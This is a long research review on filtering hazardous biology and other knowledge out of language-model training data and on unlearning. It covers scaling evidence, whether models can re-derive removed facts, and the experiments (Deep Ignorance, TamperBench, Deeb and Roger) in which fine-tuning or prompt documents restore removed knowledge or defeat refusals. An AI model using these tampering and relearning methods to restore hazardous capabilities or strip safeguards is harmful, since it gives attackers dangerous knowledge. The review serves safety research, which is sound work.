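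Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on exactly how a developer filters, and the two company experiments fit that view. Anthropic's results ranged from a useful reduction to a slight increase, depending on the classifier. The gpt-oss result is therefore good evidence that light filtering achieves little in a large model, but weak evidence about the effect of thorough filtering.

### The cost of discarding text

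The drawbacks of filtering may also change as models get larger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) studied filters that developers use to improve the quality of training text, not to remove hazardous content. These filters discard spam, repetition and badly written pages, and one standard pipeline keeps only about 2% of the raw web text.

Mohri and colleagues made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a public web archive. They trained models of several sizes on the original sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as many times as was useful. Filtering helped the smallest models, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best when trained for long enough on the unfiltered text.

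They then deliberately added junk documents. Documents made of random strings barely harmed large models, and documents with shuffled words even improved them. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and a large enough model can apparently use that.

Researchers project, from experiments on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, that training on the whole archive would beat training on what a standard filter keeps at around 10³⁰ operations. They put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. The projection extends far beyond the scale of their experiments and leaves out synthetic data and later stages of training, so it is very uncertain when unfiltered training would overtake filtering.

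The paper doesn't show that hazard filters stop working, though its title may suggest that. A quality filter is supposed to make the model better, so it fails if the text it discards turns out to be useful, whereas a hazard filter discards text because it is useful for harmful purposes. The paper's finding does make a hazard filter's mistakes matter more. When developers have more computing power than fresh text to train on, they would want to keep every harmless document that the filter removes by mistake.

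Existing safety experiments mostly hide this drawback. Chen and colleagues drew on a larger pool of text so that the filtered and unfiltered training sets were the same size. Shilov and colleagues trained for the same number of steps after filtering, and their filtered models were slightly better at general subjects because they trained on those subjects more. A developer who has already used most of the available text can't as easily replace what it discards. Precision therefore becomes more important as models grow, which favours removing individual tokens rather than whole documents.

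The results with shuffled documents also give some support to the worry about missed text. If a large model can learn from sentences with no word order, it may be able to learn a subject from the scattered fragments that a filter misses. But nobody has tested this with a hazardous subject, and learning which words go together falls far short of learning a laboratory procedure.

### How far the experiments are from the largest models

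The table gives the largest run in each main experiment. The compute estimates assume six operations per parameter per token, and the last column compares them with 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Compute (operations) | Times smaller than a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 3.7 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 90 million |
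| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 21 billion | 1 × 10²⁰ | 4 million |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 million |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 170,000 |
| Maiwald and colleagues (proteins) | 3 billion | 315 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 90,000 |

Rathi and Radford's trend covers a roughly 900-fold range of compute. Applying it to a frontier model means assuming that it continues as compute grows by a further factor of more than a million.

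Real models also train for much longer relative to their size. Mohri and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek V4, which trained on about 600 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in most of these experiments. Longer training might make filtering more effective, since Maiwald and colleagues found that the damage from filtering kept growing throughout training in their two largest model sizes. But it also gives a model more exposure to whatever the filter missed, and the labels in that study were much cleaner than a web filter's.

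Work from late 2026 hasn't settled whether filtering works better or worse on larger models. The October and November experiments by Maiwald and colleagues and by Glarou and Jaggi used models of no more than 3 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, but the company changed the model's reinforcement learning tasks along with its training text, and a comparison at one size can't show a trend. Other developers still filter for different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from a new model's pretraining text, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

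The largest public matched pair of filtered and unfiltered language models is probably still the one from *Deep Ignorance*, at 6.9 billion parameters. The companies that could test much larger pairs have said little about their results, and Jerry Wei's account of Anthropic's attempts includes no figures. It seems reasonable to expect thorough filtering to remove some ability from a frontier model, but nobody should plan around a slowdown of thousands of times.

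## Whether a capable model can rebuild what was removed

Even a filter that caught every document on a hazardous subject would leave the model with all the knowledge around it. When O'Brien and colleagues released *Deep Ignorance* in 2025, a commenter argued that the model might be able to work out the rest:

1. A useful model has to know general science and reason well.
2. Much of the knowledge a developer wants to remove follows from general science.
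3. Someone can therefore describe the result they want without naming the subject, and the model can work out how to get it.
4. The model would use the same abilities for this as for harmless work, so a developer could prevent it only by removing whole sciences or making the model worse at reasoning.

The commenter asked whether the team had tried indirect requests. Another reader was blunter and thought any model so easily kept ignorant isn't very smart.

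People who favour knowledge shaping take the possibility of rebuilding seriously. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that a large model may reassemble dangerous knowledge from the concepts it kept, and think this makes absolute guarantees very hard to give. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless text that passed a filter. *REDaCT* (2026), which is about unlearning in models that write out their reasoning, defines the goal as preventing a model from stating the removed information or rebuilding it in that reasoning.

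The second step is the weak one, because it is true of some knowledge and false of the rest.

### What follows from principles and what doesn't

Ignoring air resistance, a stone dropped from height h takes t = √(2h/g) to reach the ground. A model that had never read about falling objects could get this formula from the laws of motion and a little calculus. But it couldn't find g, the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface, just by thinking harder. Someone had to measure it. However, if the training data still contained the gravitational constant G and the Earth's mass M and radius R, the model could calculate g from those:

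g = GM/R² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × (5.97 × 10²⁴) / (6.37 × 10⁶)² ≈ 9.8 metres per second squared

A measured fact therefore stays hidden only if the remaining measurements don't imply it. A developer who wanted to hide g would also have to remove the Earth's mass or radius.

Biology has fewer of these shortcuts. Nobody can calculate from chemistry which of a thousand yeast strains makes the best bread, so bakers have to try them. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram gives a general reason that he calls computational irreducibility. For some systems, even someone who knows all the rules must follow them step by step to learn the outcome. A model might have learned every law that governs a yeast cell and still have no practical way to predict what the cell will do.

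People write down little of their practical skill. A bread recipe, for example, doesn't tell you how the dough should feel, and people learn that through trial and error. A filter therefore has little to remove, but a model also has little from which to rebuild the skill.

Fabien Roger sorted knowledge in a similar way in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. He thought that biology, especially virology, would be very hard to rediscover, even for an AI that could do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. He put most facts about an AI's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it, in the same group. He considered known classes of software flaws, persuasion techniques and jailbreaks feasible to rediscover with enough thinking time. The difference between measured and derivable knowledge explains most of this list, since a good programmer can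 deduce many of the ways a program might fail but not the name of a company's chief executive.

Roger wanted to remove the second group anyway, because a model would then have to work out the missing information, and a monitor could catch it doing so. But this protection lasts only until someone gets a model to derive the answer, because that person can write it down and pass it on.

### Facts pieced together from scattered text

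Sometimes a model draws the conclusion during training, which leaves no written reasoning for a monitor to read. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without having the distances in its prompt or reasoning step by step.

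In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, models did not reliably infer the hidden pattern from their training data. Results varied a lot with the phrasing of the prompt, especially when the pattern was complicated. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where it mattered for safety. They had also built special datasets, whereas ordinary training text mixes the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, though they noted that its variety might help. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) is more negative. It found that models had limited ability to reason from facts learned in training, although the same reasoning was easy when the facts were in the prompt.

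*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the ability slightly, reporting that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they see later. It also describes experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. This could make Roger's suggestion of burying true facts among false ones less effective, because a model might learn which documents to discount.

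A newsletter from the research institute Ai2 (2026) gives an example closer to practical data filtering. Researchers who studied Ai2's model Olmo 3 found that a model can guess some of what a drug does from the form of its name. Drugs whose names end in "-olol", for instance, are usually beta blockers, which slow the heart. A model could therefore guess that such a drug slows the heart even if a medical filter had removed every description of it from the training data.

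These are all short inferences, though. Guessing a drug's class from its name takes much less reasoning than working out how to make the drug.

### Experiments in rediscovery

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test. They chose 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They used unlearning to make three small models of 4 to 12 billion parameters stop recalling one algorithm at a time. Each model then got a programming problem that required a method as fast as the unlearned one, along with a Python interpreter and feedback on its failures. Any solution that passed the tests within the time limit counted, so a model could succeed with a method of its own.

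Without hints, the three models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, although each model had 128 attempts at every algorithm. Zhao and colleagues rated difficulty using a programming site's levels. Together, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms at the easier levels and none of the 6 at the harder ones. One failure was Strassen's method, which multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. A model could in principle derive it using only algebra, but the idea is not obvious. Feedback from a much stronger model raised one model's average success rate from 20.5% to 36.6%, but that model recovered no additional algorithms. With a step-by-step explanation, two of the models recovered all 20.

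The result is hard to interpret because unlearning removes knowledge imperfectly. Both reasoning models recovered Dijkstra's method more than half the time, but it was also the algorithm they had forgotten least, so they may sometimes have remembered it rather than rebuilt it. Unlearning may also have caused some of the failures by damaging the models' general abilities. The largest model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to an average of 68.0% after unlearning, and to 45.6% in the version that had lost one of the nine unrecovered algorithms. The other reasoning model kept most of its mathematical ability and still failed on all nine, so damage probably isn't the whole explanation.

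Training a model only on old text is a cleaner way to keep later knowledge out of it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The training text contained no computer programs, but when given a few examples in Python, the model could write some very simple ones, mostly a single line or a small change to an example. Larger models of this kind did slowly but steadily better. However, some later text slipped past the filter and gave talkie information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, which is a good reason to suspect leakage when a model appears to rediscover something.

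Others have given historical models harder tasks. The newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin 张佳欣, 2026) describes a model that Michael Hla trained only on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. Asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books with little sign of understanding.

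These failures would be more reassuring if the models were stronger. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists Hla's GPT-1900 at 3.3 billion parameters, and talkie is the largest historical model in its comparison. The method may never be able to test models as capable as the ones people worry about. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough historical text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind current models.

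### What the discoveries of 2026 change

The commenter who made the re-derivation argument in 2025 acknowledged that it might never matter in practice, because rediscovery is a kind of innovation and language models had been pretty bad at innovation. In January 2026 Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, still didn't think models could make novel discoveries, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries*.

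That May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, using 64 subagents, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, in just under an hour. By autumn, AI systems were settling even more famous problems. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers the Erdős result a conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions and didn't just search by brute force. Given these results, the claim that models don't innovate is no longer a sound defense of filtering.

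But mathematics is the most favourable case for the re-derivation argument. A proof needs no new information from the outside world, and a computer can check it, so a system can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. A model asked for the melting point of a new compound might produce fifty plausible numbers, and a proof checker couldn't identify the right one. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) similarly distinguishes deduction, which guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, from forming a new explanation from experience, and argues that language models are structurally incapable of the second. That claim looks too strong after the year's results, but deduction still can't supply a measurement that nobody has made.

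The systems that made these discoveries had also been trained on the mathematical literature, and Mullainathan points out that the Erdős disproof combined ideas already in it. A filtered model is in a worse position because the filter removed the ideas closest to the answer.

The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that physicists re-examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found that only 12 were genuine physics errors. After they fixed the flawed questions, scores rose as high as 94%. So leading models are very good at applying known physics, which is most of what the argument that models can re-derive removed knowledge depends on. They have also found some new physics, including a formula in particle physics described by Anthropic (2026), which notes that the task suited language models because it involved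 finding structure in complicated symbolic expressions.

Models do less well when they have to infer a law from data. Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to Zhang, the model produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. The result is weak evidence about the best language models, because this model was specialised for orbits, but it does show that a model can learn something about a subject without finding the principle from which the rest follows.

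### Regaining a skill by practice

A model that can't derive a skill might still pick it up by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model has to succeed occasionally, or at least earn partial credit, for there to be anything to reinforce. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

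1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries on average has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts that Zhao and colleagues allowed. Given 10,000 attempts, it would succeed about 100 times, which might be enough to learn from. So practice might recover some of the nine algorithms that their models never found.

A model can easily make 10,000 attempts at any task a computer can score, and learn from the results. This is a good reason for Moonshot to have removed cybersecurity tasks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's reinforcement learning as well as from its training text. But the removal may have only a limited effect, because ordinary programming practice exercises many of the same skills.

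Laboratory work is much slower. If an experiment takes two weeks, 10,000 attempts in a row would take nearly 400 years. But a laboratory can run many experiments at once. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes AI systems connected to automated laboratories that design experiments, run them and use the results to plan the next ones. A model connected to such a laboratory could find by experiment what it can't derive. Removing the knowledge from the model would then protect only against people who don't have that equipment.

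In continual learning, a model keeps updating its parameters after release, so it would permanently retain anything it regained. A reader asked Roland and colleagues whether their removable modules would still be useful once models could learn continually and re-derive whatever was missing. They thought that both the modules and filtering would be, because a hosted model's developer could notice the re-derivation and intervene, and because a model needs more computing power to work something out than to use what it already knows.

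That answer is reasonable, but Roland and colleagues kept things simple by discussing only a model that reads a huge amount of virology in its prompt and forgets it afterwards. A model that learned continually would have to read the material only once. It would then have the knowledge in its parameters, possibly spread through the general ones that the developer can't delete. The developer would have to keep testing whether the knowledge had returned, and couldn't test copies that other people had downloaded.

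### Where the argument succeeds

The re-derivation argument is strongest for knowledge that a computer can check and that follows from things a useful model has to know. This covers mathematics, algorithms and much of cybersecurity. The models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment often failed even there, but they were tiny by current standards, and the discoveries of 2026 are better evidence of what the best models are becoming able to do. Filtering these subjects probably just delays models from rebuilding them. Siddiqui and colleagues, answering a related objection that removal is futile, say that making a capability harder to obtain is worthwhile even if an attacker with unlimited resources would still succeed. This is fair as long as the difficulty doesn't fall quickly, but for derivable knowledge it probably will.

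The argument mostly fails for virology and other subjects built on measurements. Better reasoning doesn't produce missing data, so a developer can remove the measurements without badly weakening the model, provided the remaining text doesn't imply them. Chemistry is a mixed case because chemists can calculate some properties but have to measure others.

A fact that can only be measured today may become predictable later. Biologists once had to work out the shape of almost every protein in the laboratory. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, now predicts many of these shapes from the protein's sequence, having learned from the thousands that biologists had already measured. A developer deciding what to filter therefore has to consider both what today's models can deduce and what a future model could predict from the measurements left in its training data.

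## Whether removed knowledge can be put back by someone else

Even if a model can't infer the missing knowledge, a person can supply it. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing subject, and anyone who can prompt it can paste in the relevant documents. Fine-tuning is much easier when the knowledge is still in the model but suppressed than when it is absent, so researchers first need a way to tell the two cases apart.

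### A test for hidden knowledge

Suppose a developer applies unlearning to a model, and the model then gets virology questions wrong. It may no longer contain the answers, or it may have learned not to give them. Fine-tuning it on virology and seeing its score rise doesn't show which is true, because the fine-tuning could have taught it the answers again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test that avoids this problem.

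They start from a strict definition. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the final parameters would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the trained parameters, U the unlearning method, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it:

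1. They collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split them into five groups of 157.
2. They apply unlearning to all five groups.
3. They fine-tune the model on four of the groups, which makes 628 facts.
4. They ask it about the fifth group, which the fine-tuning didn't cover.

If unlearning removed the information, practising the first four groups shouldn't help with the fifth. If the score on the fifth group jumps, the model had the answers all along. To express the result as a single number, they put the original model through the same fine-tuning and compare:

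recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

A model with no knowledge of the subject would still have a recovery rate above zero, because the questions are multiple-choice with four options and guessing gets 25% right. If the original model scored 75%, guessing would give a recovery rate of 33%.

Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods: RMU, a version of gradient ascent that also trains on harmless text to limit the damage, and training the model on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to preserve fell to 25%, fine-tuning still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

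Their fourth dataset, which paired random names with random birthdays that they first taught the model by fine-tuning, eventually gave a different result. In the original version, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and unlearning seemed to fail as it had on the other datasets. A conference reviewer's comments led them to the error. When they fixed it and reran the experiments, the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the three methods. This is close to the result for a model that had never seen the birthdays, which got at most 31.2% of them right after the same fine-tuning. The third method, RMU, still had a high recovery rate.

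The correction didn't change the poor results for unlearning knowledge from pretraining, but it cast doubt on a common way of testing unlearning. Researchers often use invented facts because they know exactly what the model has learned and when. If unlearning works on facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning but fails on facts from pretraining, these tests will make methods look better than they are. In the discussion under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger says the evidence that fine-tuning is shallow and easy to reverse has grown stronger. A reader suggested instead that a model stores random birthdays in isolation, so retraining it on some of them can't restore the others. Roger found this plausible but pointed out that the exact years of historical events are nearly as isolated, and the model recovered those about as well as ordinary exam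 questions. He has only one dataset of invented facts, so nobody knows how far the problem extends.

The test can prove that a model still has knowledge it seemed to have lost, but it can't prove that the knowledge is gone. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some facts wouldn't recover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to construct a difficult case by making a model forget certain birthdays while remembering other, similar ones. Its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning quickly brought it back to 83%. A more serious limitation is that the test needs facts that are independent of each other. It can't measure whether a model has lost the ability to write code, because training on some coding tasks would teach it others even if the ability were gone. Many of the worries about weapons also concern skills, so an unlearning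 method could pass this test without settling the question people care about most.

### The record of tamper-resistant training

Even if unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer might still try to make that knowledge hard to uncover. Tamper-resistant training does this by simulating an attacker who chooses the size of each training step, which parameters to change, and what text to use. The developer only has enough compute to simulate some combinations of these choices, so the model may resist the expected attacks but remain just as vulnerable to a slightly different one.

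The developer also can't change the weights once they are public, whereas the attacker can try many settings and keep whichever works best. Roger recalls that one well-known defence failed when the attacker chose a better step size, and that another failed against a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than the one its designers had mainly prepared for. He thinks the second defence could be adapted to handle that attack, but he isn't reassured, because it didn't generalise by itself. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) similarly reports that none of a range of familiar unlearning methods prevented a model from relearning hazardous biology once the researchers had tried enough step sizes.

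*TamperBench* standardises this search. It tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, usually with 40 trials for each combination of model and attack. An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that agrees to everything but no longer works properly is of little use. Each model gets a harmfulness score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answers harmful requests. Every model scored more than 0.74 under at least one attack. One defence cut the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one.

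A smaller experiment in the same work shows why the developers of a defence can honestly report success. The researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, a short one that used little harmful data. On one model, the harmfulness score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence they had tuned this way.

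These experiments, though, measured whether models refuse requests rather than what knowledge they contain. *TamperBench* is therefore strong evidence against protecting an open-weight model with refusals, but only indirect evidence about whether removed knowledge can be restored.

Two methods from 2026 make removed knowledge harder to put back than earlier methods did. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) introduces one of them, MCU, which works on the minor components of a model's internal representations. Adding MCU to earlier methods lowered accuracy on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and historical dates after relearning. The best results came from combining it with another recent technique, which suggests that the two fix different weaknesses.

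*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) gives clearer figures for its own method. A model unlearned with a standard method answered 26% of questions correctly on a four-option test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. After relearning from 60 samples, it answered 63% correctly. With the new method added, accuracy after the same 60 samples was 36%. The paper reports these results as unlearning effectiveness, which is 1 minus accuracy (0.74, 0.37 and 0.64).

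That is a large improvement, but an attack using 60 samples is very small. Short tests are common in this field. O'Brien and colleagues compared ten earlier studies that tried to restore knowledge of hazardous biology, and four of them had stopped after 20 training steps or fewer. The new methods may well be better than the old ones, but outside testers have often broken defences that looked good in their inventors' own tests. A developer shouldn't rely on either until someone else has attacked it for much longer.

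### The Deep Ignorance study

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering against a much longer attack. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and some on text with hazardous biology removed. Their filters added at most 0.83% to the computing power needed for training. A contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs, which helps to explain why few academic groups have repeated the experiment.

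O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge. Three other language models could answer 405 of the questions, nearly a third, from the options alone, so the researchers dropped those. They also added a second format, in which they never show the model the options together and check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

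The two formats give noticeably different pictures. With the options hidden, the unfiltered model got 36.3% right and the most strictly filtered one 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. With the options visible, the scores were 43.0% and 35.4%, so the filtered model kept

(35.4 − 25) / (43.0 − 25) ≈ 58%

of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that may still be skill at multiple-choice tests. Extra practice with the format raised filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, so the filtered models weren't doing badly just because the format was unfamiliar. It seems fair to conclude that the filter removed most of the specific knowledge, but the claim that the models fell to chance is true of only one format.

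The team then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models were still substantially resistant to relearning it when the experiment ended, after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The team also tested unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a technique applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever a forbidden subject comes up. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with circuit breaking.

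The two methods differed just as clearly after harmless fine-tuning. When the team trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. People fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes all the time, so a safeguard that they can remove by accident offers little protection, even when they mean no harm.

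This durability seems to apply to knowledge but not to attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. Those models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that a model can produce abuse without precise information, whereas technical facts come from a small part of the training text and are hard to replace.

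### Documents in the prompt

The filter did not stop a model from using documents that a person supplied. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts of papers on the hazardous subject. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in models from which a developer has deleted localised knowledge.

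Circuit breaking did much better than filtering when the model was given documents on the subject. It disrupts the model's handling of the subject itself, so a model with this protection often failed even when a document contained the answer. Filtering withstands fine-tuning, so the two methods looked like a good pair.

Filtering and circuit breaking together failed when the team both fine-tuned the models and put the abstract in the prompt. Every model they tested then answered well, probably because fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and the abstract supplied what the filter had kept out. Casper and colleagues say that no existing safeguard against supplied documents also resists tampering.

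The test was easy by design, since any model that can read should pass it. The result shows that filtering doesn't make a model useless on a subject, but it doesn't show how well a filtered model would handle fifty papers that disagree with one another, or whether it would notice that all of them leave out an important step.

Someone who restores the knowledge by supplying documents doesn't need to know how to train a model, but has to find the right documents and give them to the model each time. Fine-tuning takes more skill but only has to be done once.

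### Filtering and unlearning on the same scale

*Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking but not with RMU. Two other groups compared filtering and RMU by counting how many training tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered one. Shilov and colleagues did this for biology in a model with 254 million parameters, and Rathi and Radford did it for medicine in models with up to 1.8 billion.

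| Method | Tokens to restore biology (Shilov and colleagues) | Compared with RMU | Tokens to restore medicine, compared with RMU (Rathi and Radford) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 85 to 92 million | 6.5 to 7 times | 1.5 times |
| Masking the loss on single tokens | not tested | not tested | 3 times |
| Removing single tokens | not tested | not tested | 13 times |
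| Knowledge localisation | 92 million | 7 times | not tested |

In both experiments, knowledge was harder to restore after filtering than after unlearning. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, or about 137 million tokens. The researchers needed 92 million tokens to restore a strictly filtered model, about two-thirds as much biology as an unfiltered model would have seen. That is close to teaching the subject from the beginning. The unlearned model needed less than a tenth of the original amount, which fits with Deeb and Roger's finding that most of the knowledge was still there.

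Document filtering did less well in the medical results, where it was only 1.5 times as hard to undo as RMU. It isn't clear why the advantage was so much smaller. The reason may be that Wikipedia articles are easy to sort by subject, while ordinary web pages mix a few medical sentences into text about something else. Removing individual tokens was much more effective, though only Rathi and Radford have tested it in this way.

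They also found that as models grew, restoring the lost knowledge took less computing power relative to pretraining, which gives the attacker an advantage in this one respect. This was true of every method, and the share fell fastest for RMU. The result is consistent with the finding that filtering causes a larger compute slowdown in larger models, because the slowdown describes how poorly a model learns medicine from text with the medicine taken out, while an attacker fine-tunes the model on text that contains it.

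Restoring removed knowledge can take more computing power even as it takes a smaller share of what pretraining used. For example, if pretraining used 100 times as much computing power and the share needed for restoration fell to a fifth (both numbers are invented), restoration would take 20 times as much as before. Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models needed more examples to relearn what filtering had removed. But the computing power an attacker needs grows much more slowly than the amount the developer needs, and nobody has measured the attacker's requirement on a model of the size that worries people.

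### Impossible or merely expensive

Removed knowledge can come back if someone extracts what the model still holds or teaches it the subject again. In principle, a perfect filter would prevent extraction completely and pass Deeb and Roger's test, because a model that never saw the facts has nothing to extract. No method can completely prevent someone from teaching an open-weight model, because whoever has a copy can change its parameters at will, and could even replace them all and train from scratch.

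A developer of open-weight models can therefore only hope to make restoration expensive, as Casper and colleagues accept. They aren't sure that even this is achievable to a useful degree, and the price of computing power gives them good reason for doubt. With the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the whole attack in *Deep Ignorance* comes to

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

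That takes about 8.6 hours on one modern AI chip and costs $26 at a rental price of $3 an hour. The same number of tokens would cost $2,600 for a model 100 times larger. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars.

Supporters and sceptics can therefore disagree about the same graph, which plots a model's score on hazardous biology against the amount of fine-tuning, up to 300 million tokens. Supporters emphasise that the filtered models stay well below the unfiltered one for more than ten times as long as any earlier safeguard lasted, in a field where most defences had failed within a few hundred steps. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Casper presented this as evidence that filtering can be a powerful tool. Sceptics emphasise how little fine-tuning this is, since 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of what the model was trained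 on in pretraining and costs less than a restaurant meal for two. They can add that the experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, so the full cost of restoring the knowledge is unknown.

Neither side has misread the result. Supporters are comparing filtering with other safeguards, and sceptics are comparing it with an attacker's budget.

O'Brien and colleagues anticipated the sceptics' objection, writing that 10,000 steps isn't very much in absolute terms and that a person who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands. They hope the cost of data will deter attackers. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, so they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and would need a lot of expert time, to assemble good text about a truly dangerous subject.

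This is a better argument than one based on computing power, but the $200,000 also paid for writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. If the missing knowledge is in the open literature, the main difficulty is knowing which papers matter. If it's in restricted documents or known only to a few specialists, getting the data could be a real obstacle, but a filter would have had little to remove. The argument works best for knowledge that is public but scattered and hard for an outsider to recognise. O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting such text relates to how much a model learns from it.

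Only one person may have to pay to restore the knowledge, because that person can upload the altered model for everyone else to download for free. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Restoring a scientific subject takes more work than removing refusals, so fewer people will do it, but they needn't have bad intentions. A biologist who wants a better research assistant might fine-tune a filtered model on virology and share the result with colleagues. A developer who relies on restoration being expensive therefore has to consider what it would cost the most capable person willing to publish the result, rather than a typical attacker.

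Even by this standard, filtering is worth far more than unlearning. It probably stops people who would only download a model and ask it questions, and people who would give up after briefly trying to fine-tune it, but not a group with some money, an engineer and a biologist. Nobody has measured how much it slows down a person with ordinary technical skills and no training in biology, who would have to find the right training text without knowing the subject.

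## What a robust success would change

Filtering makes removed knowledge harder to restore, but nobody has shown that it makes restoring it hard enough to stop a determined group. If a better method did, its value would depend on who behaved differently as a result, which would in turn depend on how well the method worked.

### Three grades of success

Each of these grades includes the ones above it:

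- Prompt-proof: nobody can get the knowledge out of the model by asking for it, even with a jailbreak.
- Cheap-attack-proof: a few hundred dollars' worth of fine-tuning doesn't bring it back.
- Fully robust: nothing much cheaper than training a new model brings it back, and the model can't make use of documents on the subject that someone puts in its prompt.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* came fairly close to resisting all prompt-based attacks, but an attack using about $26 of computing power restored some of the knowledge that filtering had kept out. No existing method makes a model fully robust.

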